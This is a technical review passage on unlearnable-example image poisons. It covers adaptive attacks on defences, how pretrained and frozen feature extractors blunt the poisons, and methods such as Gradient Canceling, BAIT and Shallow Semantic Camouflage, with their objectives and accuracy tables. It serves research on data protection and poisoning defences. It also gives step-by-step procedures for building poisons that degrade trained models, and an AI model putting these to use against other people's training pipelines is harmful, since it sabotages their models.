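An owner who knows which defence to expect can optimise the poison against it. An early example is robust error-minimising noise, from 2022, which is made with an adversarially trained surrogate instead of an ordinary one so that it still works on networks trained the same way. Jiang and colleagues report that adversarial training reaches 84.8% accuracy on ordinary error-minimising noise and 49.2% on the robust kind. The robust noise doesn't always show this advantage. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured 60.8% accuracy on it, and Wang, Lu and colleagues measured 85.5%. Some of the variation may come from differences in how large a change the networks were trained to withstand.

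AUE amounts to an adaptive poison against greyscale, although its intended target was SimCLR. Changing only the augmentation in the poisoner's code defeated the greyscale part of ISS, and the ISS paper acknowledges that the method is open to adaptive attacks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive poison against ECLIPSE. They turned the network inside the diffusion model into a classifier and computed error-minimising noise on it, with the random greyscale and extra noise included. Under this poison, accuracy was 25.9% without a defence and 82.6% with ECLIPSE. The attack is weaker than it sounds because it uses the diffusion model's architecture but never sends a gradient through the purification process, which adds noise and then removes it. A poisoner who did that would need much more computing time, and might still fail because the added noise is different every time.

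None of the experiments tests CP against a defence that the poisoner anticipated. Matrix completion would be an obvious defence to try first, since it gives the best published result against CP without clean data. Even a successful adaptive poison would protect only images that the owner hadn't yet released. Photographs poisoned with CP in 2022 and put online still contain the same noise, and a trainer can use any defence invented since.

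## 2024–2026: Training that starts from a pretrained model

In nearly all the image-classification experiments so far, the network started from random weights, and the noise worked because the network could learn it before learning the content of the images. Few people train classifiers from scratch. Someone with a few thousand photographs usually adapts a network already trained on ImageNet or captioned web images. That network has features for recognising dogs, for example, before it sees any poisoned images, so the poison has to displace those features or stop the trainer from using them.

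The trainer can adapt the network in two ways. One is to freeze the extractor and train only a new linear layer on top, in which case the poison can't damage the features and can only mislead the layer that reads them. The other is to fine-tune all the weights, which gives the poison a chance to overwrite what was there. MEM's face study and MMGuard poisoned image–text models of this second kind, with mixed success. (A poisoner who uses a pretrained surrogate, as in *Unlearnable Clusters*, is a separate matter, since the trainer there still starts from random weights.)

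The use of pretrained features as a defence predates 2024. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts* (2021), the first version of their paper on linearly separable noise, Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed training only a linear layer on features from a pretrained network. They reported that this defeated the poisons of the time, but said the pretraining data should resemble the poisoned data.

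*CUDA* (2023), which introduced the class-wise blur of the same name, soon provided a counterexample. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on blurred CIFAR-10 images gave 42.4% accuracy, compared with 94.2% after fine-tuning on clean images. Training only the last layer gave 48.2%. A blur may be harder to overcome than added noise because it changes the picture itself.

### Poisoning only the last layer

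Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, assume that the extractor is trustworthy and frozen, and measure how much harm a poisoner can do through the linear layer alone. They use "fine-tuning" in an unusual sense, to mean training only the linear layer on the dataset the extractor learned from, and "transfer learning" to mean training only that layer on a different dataset.

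The first case used a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and the second used a ResNet-50 trained with a later version of MoCo on ImageNet. With clean CIFAR-10 images, the linear layer reached 89.7% accuracy in the first case and 93.0% in the second.

Most of their attacks add new images to a clean dataset instead of altering existing ones. The poisoned fraction is the number of added images divided by the number of clean ones, so 3% means 1,500 poisoned images added to 50,000 clean ones. The poisoner knows the dataset, the extractor's weights and the training procedure.

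The main attack, Gradient Canceling, first picks weights $\hat\omega$ for the linear layer that classify badly. It then looks for images $\nu$ that make training stop there:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \tfrac12\big\|\nabla_\omega\,\ell(f(\mu);\hat\omega)+\nabla_\omega\,\ell(f(\nu);\hat\omega)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the frozen extractor, $\mu$ is the clean data and $\ell$ is the loss. The clean images pull the weights away from $\hat\omega$, and the poisoned images have to pull back equally hard. If 3% of the training images are poisoned, each one has to pull about 33 times as hard as a clean image, which an ordinary-looking picture can't easily do.

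A second attack, feature matching, first finds feature vectors that would cancel the pull, then searches for images that produce those vectors and still look much like real ones. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor, 3% | CIFAR-10 extractor, 100% | ImageNet extractor, 3% | ImageNet extractor, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, any image allowed | 29.5 | 36.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
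| Gradient Canceling, images kept close to real ones | 2.5 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 17.0 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 42.3 |

The images in the first row are meaningless noise, with pixel values up to hundreds of times the normal range, so anyone who checks the range would remove them. About 12% of the images in the last row were also out of range, and without them the loss fell from 21.5 points to 7.2. A small number of plausible-looking images can therefore do some harm through a frozen extractor, but much less than it first appears from the table.

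Poisoning does more harm when the new images differ from the pretraining data. On PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, feature matching at a 3% poisoning rate still lowered accuracy by 15.3 points after Lu and colleagues removed the abnormal images. This fits the condition Yu and colleagues attached to their defence.

The test closest to the rest of this subject used sample-wise error-minimising noise on every training image, with CIFAR-10 as the poisoned dataset throughout.

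| Starting weights | What the trainer updates | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ResNet-18 | Everything | 94.8 | 19.9 |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Everything | 95.2 | 68.8 |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Linear layer | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Random, ResNet-50 | Everything | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | Everything | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | Linear layer | 93.0 | 85.2 |

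Good starting weights recover most of the lost accuracy, and freezing them recovers most of the rest, even though the frozen case favoured the poisoner, who computed the noise against the same extractor that the trainer used. The rows with ImageNet pretraining are more relevant to an owner than those with CIFAR-10 pretraining, where protection would have come too late because the trainer had already learned from the clean pictures without their labels.

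Noise made for this exact extractor probably does so little because error-minimising noise moves a dog's features further towards the region that the linear layer already assigns to dogs. After training on these exaggerated dog features, the layer's weights still point in roughly the right direction. Adversarial poisoning could instead turn them the wrong way, as in the earlier example with shape and texture. It would be more dangerous for a frozen extractor, but Lu and colleagues didn't test it.

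### Older poisons on ImageNet weights

*When Priors Backfire* describes itself as the first attempt to expose this vulnerability. That overlooks the work from 2021 to 2024, but the paper tests many more poisons than the earlier work did. The trainer starts from ImageNet weights and fine-tunes all of them at a low learning rate. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in per cent, and only the first column is for training from scratch.

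| Poison | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | House numbers, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 55.7 | 91.0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 61.8 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| TUE | 10.7 | 82.7 | 55.2 | 41.2 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2 | 74.5 | 55.2 | 76.5 |
| Synthetic clustered noise | 13.5 | 54.2 | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.3 | 23.2 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
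| One for All | 41.3 | 65.7 | 33.7 | 81.5 |
| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 14.4 |

TUE, Ren and colleagues' poison that combines a contrastive loss with a term for separating the classes, is the second most effective poison in the first column and the least effective in the second. Pretraining makes it almost harmless on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In earlier tests, a slight blur or strong augmentation had also removed most of its effect.

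On house numbers, TUE still lowers accuracy by about 50 points. Features learned from ImageNet photographs are presumably less useful for reading digits, so the network has to learn more from the poisoned images and the noise has more effect. Results from other starting points partly support this explanation. When the poisoned dataset was CIFAR-10, accuracy under TUE was 49.0% after pretraining on house numbers and 82.3% after pretraining on CIFAR-100. When the poisoned dataset was CIFAR-100, however, the two starting points tested gave almost the same accuracy, about 61% after pretraining on CIFAR-10 and 62% after pretraining on house numbers.

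The older poisons might fail only because the poisoner computed them on an untrained surrogate, so the paper remade three of them with an ImageNet-pretrained one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 82.72% to 82.65% under TUE and from 61.8% to 59.8% under error-minimising noise. It fell much more under robust error-minimising noise, from 74.5% to 56.1%, but the trainer still had a usable model.

The clean accuracy of 84.1% is a weak point in these experiments. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images reaches about 94%, so pretraining lowers accuracy here by about ten points even without poison. Two of the from-scratch figures, for error-minimising noise and synthetic clustered noise, also match the figures in the papers that introduced those poisons to two decimal places. If they were taken from those papers, the first two columns compare different training set-ups as well as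 different starting weights.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem. It replaced more and more of the four groups of layers in a pretrained ResNet-18 with randomly initialised ones, until nothing pretrained was left. Accuracy on the poisoned images fell steadily as more groups were replaced.

The training curves suggest why a pretrained network resists the poison. When training starts from random weights, error-minimising noise soon lowers the loss, and the weights hardly move afterwards. When it starts from pretrained weights, the weights move about as far as they do on clean data, and accuracy on clean test images rises together with accuracy on the poisoned training images. Image content seems to replace the noise as the shortcut. The pretrained network can already use that content, so it lowers the loss that way first, leaving little for the noise to reduce.

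Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet resisted even better than convolutional networks. Under TUE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90%.

### BAIT: noise that has to beat the picture

The paper's own poison is BAIT, short for Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets. It gives each class $i$ a shared pattern $\delta^i$ and solves two nested problems:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\qquad i\neq j$$

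The inner problem simulates the trainer. The surrogate learns from, for example, a dog picture with the dog pattern and the label "dog". The outer problem adjusts the patterns. It puts the cat pattern on the dog picture and changes the pattern until the surrogate classifies the picture as "cat".

The poisoner uses the wrong pairings only while computing the noise. In the released dataset, every dog image has the dog pattern and its true label, so BAIT is clean-label. It also needs the labels at every step.

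With ordinary error-minimising noise, the pattern for the dog class appears only on pictures of dogs. A pretrained surrogate can recognise the dog without the pattern, so optimisation does little to strengthen the noise. BAIT tests each pattern on pictures of other classes, where only the pattern indicates the intended class and the rest of the picture points to a different one.

One round of the computation works like this:

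1. The poisoner copies the surrogate and trains the copy for one step on correctly matched images and patterns.
2. The poisoner uses the updated copy to measure the loss on the mismatched pairs, and changes the noise to lower it. A generator network produces the noise, and averaging over each class gives the shared pattern.
3. The poisoner trains the real surrogate for a step on images with the new noise.

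The wrong class $j$ gets harder as the rounds go on. It is first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then a random class, and finally the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. On CIFAR-10, the first stage alone lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.7%, the second to 20.6% and the third to 14.4%.

BAIT is almost as effective with an untrained surrogate as with a pretrained one. On CIFAR-100, it limited a pretrained network's accuracy to 22.8% with the untrained surrogate and 20.8% with the pretrained one. Together with the results for the remade TUE, this is good evidence that the objective matters more than access to pretrained weights.

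The noise doesn't seem to do extra damage to the pretrained features, either. Fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy by 55.3 points, and fine-tuning on BAIT images lowered it by 55.4.

Heavy JPEG compression defeats BAIT. Accuracy is 27.5% at quality 20 but 68.1% at quality 10, compared with 74.0% for clean images also compressed at quality 10. The paper points out that images compressed this heavily have obvious artefacts. The artefacts matter little to a trainer who wants a classifier, but the compression lowers accuracy by ten points if the data turn out to be clean.

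Leaving a tenth of CIFAR-10 unpoisoned has a similar effect. Accuracy rises from 14.4% to 71.9%, above the 67.6% from training on the clean tenth alone. BAIT is also a class-wise poison, so a defender could try to find the shared pattern by averaging images and then subtract it. The paper doesn't test this defence; it tests only Cutout, two ways of blending images, and JPEG.

### Which frozen layers protect the trainer

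*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, from April 2026, freezes some layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trains the others on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The blocks are numbered 1 to 4 from the image to the output. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Poison | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Block 4 frozen | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | No frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 95.2 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
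| Error-minimising noise | 64.9 | 55.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 18.5 |
| Neural tangent attack | 67.1 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 45.8 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 24.8 | 17.3 |
| Autoregressive noise | 79.3 | 33.6 | 14.3 | 12.4 | 13.9 |

Freezing the early layers protects the trainer far more than freezing the late ones. With autoregressive noise, freezing blocks 3 and 4 gives no protection. *When Priors Backfire* reports the same tendency from freezing one block at a time. Freezing either of the first two blocks raised accuracy under several poisons, and freezing either of the last two lowered it.

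The last column, "No frozen layers", is for networks trained without pretraining, so it doesn't contradict that paper's measurement of 61.8% for error-minimising noise with every layer trainable. All the column's poisoned figures match, to two decimal places, the ones that *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* gives elsewhere for training from random weights. The table therefore has no result for a pretrained network with every layer trainable, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from loading good weights and how much from freezing them.

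That explains the largest discrepancy but not all of them. Under robust error-minimising noise, a fully trainable pretrained network reached 74.5% in *When Priors Backfire*, while the best frozen arrangement here reached 45.8%. The training recipes differ, and the low learning rate in *When Priors Backfire* may keep the network closer to its starting weights. Neither paper tests this by varying the learning rate.

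### The semantic-filter explanation

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* attributes the protection to a filter in the early layers. It measures how much of the noise gets through a set of layers $\Phi$ with a ratio called the Perturbation Transfer Rate:

$$\mathrm{PTR}=\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

If the features of a clean image have length 10 and the noise shifts them by 0.5, the rate is 0.05. In a network trained from scratch on poisoned images, the rate grows with depth. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, it stays low at every depth, and the clean and poisoned features in the first two stages have a cosine similarity above 0.98.

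The paper attributes this to frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in smooth, large-scale changes, while the poisons have a larger share in fine detail. Early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to the smooth changes, so fine-detail noise hardly affects their output.

The measurements show that little noise gets through, but frequency is probably only part of the reason. Error-minimising noise consists mostly of smooth colour changes, which such a filter ought to let through, yet the frozen layers suppress it too. Noise can pass if the poisoner computes it on those same layers. When the surrogate had the trainer's exact weights and a frozen first block, accuracy fell to between 10.3% and 28.2%, depending on which layers the trainer updated. When the surrogate had other pretrained weights, accuracy was at least 45%. The early layers therefore mainly block noise computed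 on layers with different weights.

A further experiment strengthened the supposed filter by attaching small classifiers to the early layers during pretraining on CIFAR-100, which forced those layers to carry more information about the classes. Accuracy under error-minimising noise was 57.7% after ordinary pretraining, 66.5% with a small weight on the extra classifiers and 80.6% with the largest. These results fit the explanation, but the early layers may simply have become better at recognising objects, which would help with any noise.

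### Shallow Semantic Camouflage

The paper's answer is Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), which trains the surrogate under an additional constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}=\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f'(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{Gram}(g(x_i+\delta_i))-\mathrm{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x_i))\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

Here $g$ denotes the surrogate's early layers and $g_{\text{ref}}$ those of a frozen reference network. A Gram matrix records which feature channels are active together, but not where in the image this happens. If one channel has the values 1 and 2 at two positions and another has 0 and 1, the entry for the pair is $1\times0+2\times1=2$, and it stays the same if the two positions are swapped in both channels.

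The poisoner trains the surrogate for a few steps on this loss, updates the noise once to lower the cross-entropy, restores the surrogate's earlier weights and repeats. The Gram term affects the noise only indirectly, through the surrogate's weights. It makes the surrogate's early layers respond to a poisoned image much as the reference network's do to the clean one, so the noise has to work through layers like those a trainer would freeze.

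The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10, with the early layers frozen in every row except the first. The third column shows the most effective of the seven older poisons in each row.

| Pretraining | Error-minimising noise | Best older poison | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | 65.2 | 46.9 | 33.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 53.6 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
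| CIFAR-100 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100, with early classifiers | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.2 |

SSC lowers accuracy by 9 to 14 points more than the older poisons in every pretrained case. It also works on other networks: noise made with a ResNet-18 limited the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11 to between 28.0% and 42.2%. But a network with 33% accuracy on ten classes has still learned a good deal, and accuracy rises each time the early layers are strengthened, up to 55.3% at the heaviest weight.

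SSC and BAIT have not been compared directly. BAIT's 14.4% comes from a network with all its layers trainable, which is easier to poison. *When Priors Backfire* reports that BAIT stays relatively effective when the early layers are frozen. Both methods use the class labels.

### Poisons without labels

None of these experiments includes Contrastive Poisoning (CP). The most similar method they include is TUE, which uses labels in its separability term. The poison closest to label-free is One for All, for which Chen and colleagues take the targets from text descriptions instead of class labels.

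One for All works better against pretrained models than its record on small images would suggest. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raises the accuracy of a model trained on its poisoned images from 41.3% to 65.7%. On CIFAR-100, it leaves a pretrained ResNet-18 at 33.7%, lower than any of the older label-based poisons in the comparison do, and it also leaves a ResNet-50 and a VGG-11 with lower accuracy than those poisons do. Its generator learned to move images through the feature space of a trained CLIP model, which may have produced noise that trained layers respond to. On images of house numbers, it lowers accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

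For sample-wise CP, two of the missing experiments have fairly predictable results. CP can't damage a frozen extractor, and a linear layer trained on top would gain little from relying on CP's noise, because the noise doesn't cluster by class. CP should also do little harm if the trainer fine-tunes with labels, because in most tests it barely affects supervised training even from random weights.

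The outcome is much harder to predict when the trainer continues contrastive training from a pretrained encoder. A hospital might do this to adapt an ImageNet model to thousands of unlabelled scans. The encoder would already match two views of a picture fairly well, so the noise could reduce the loss by less. But any additional way of telling images apart, including CP's noise, would still lower the contrastive loss.
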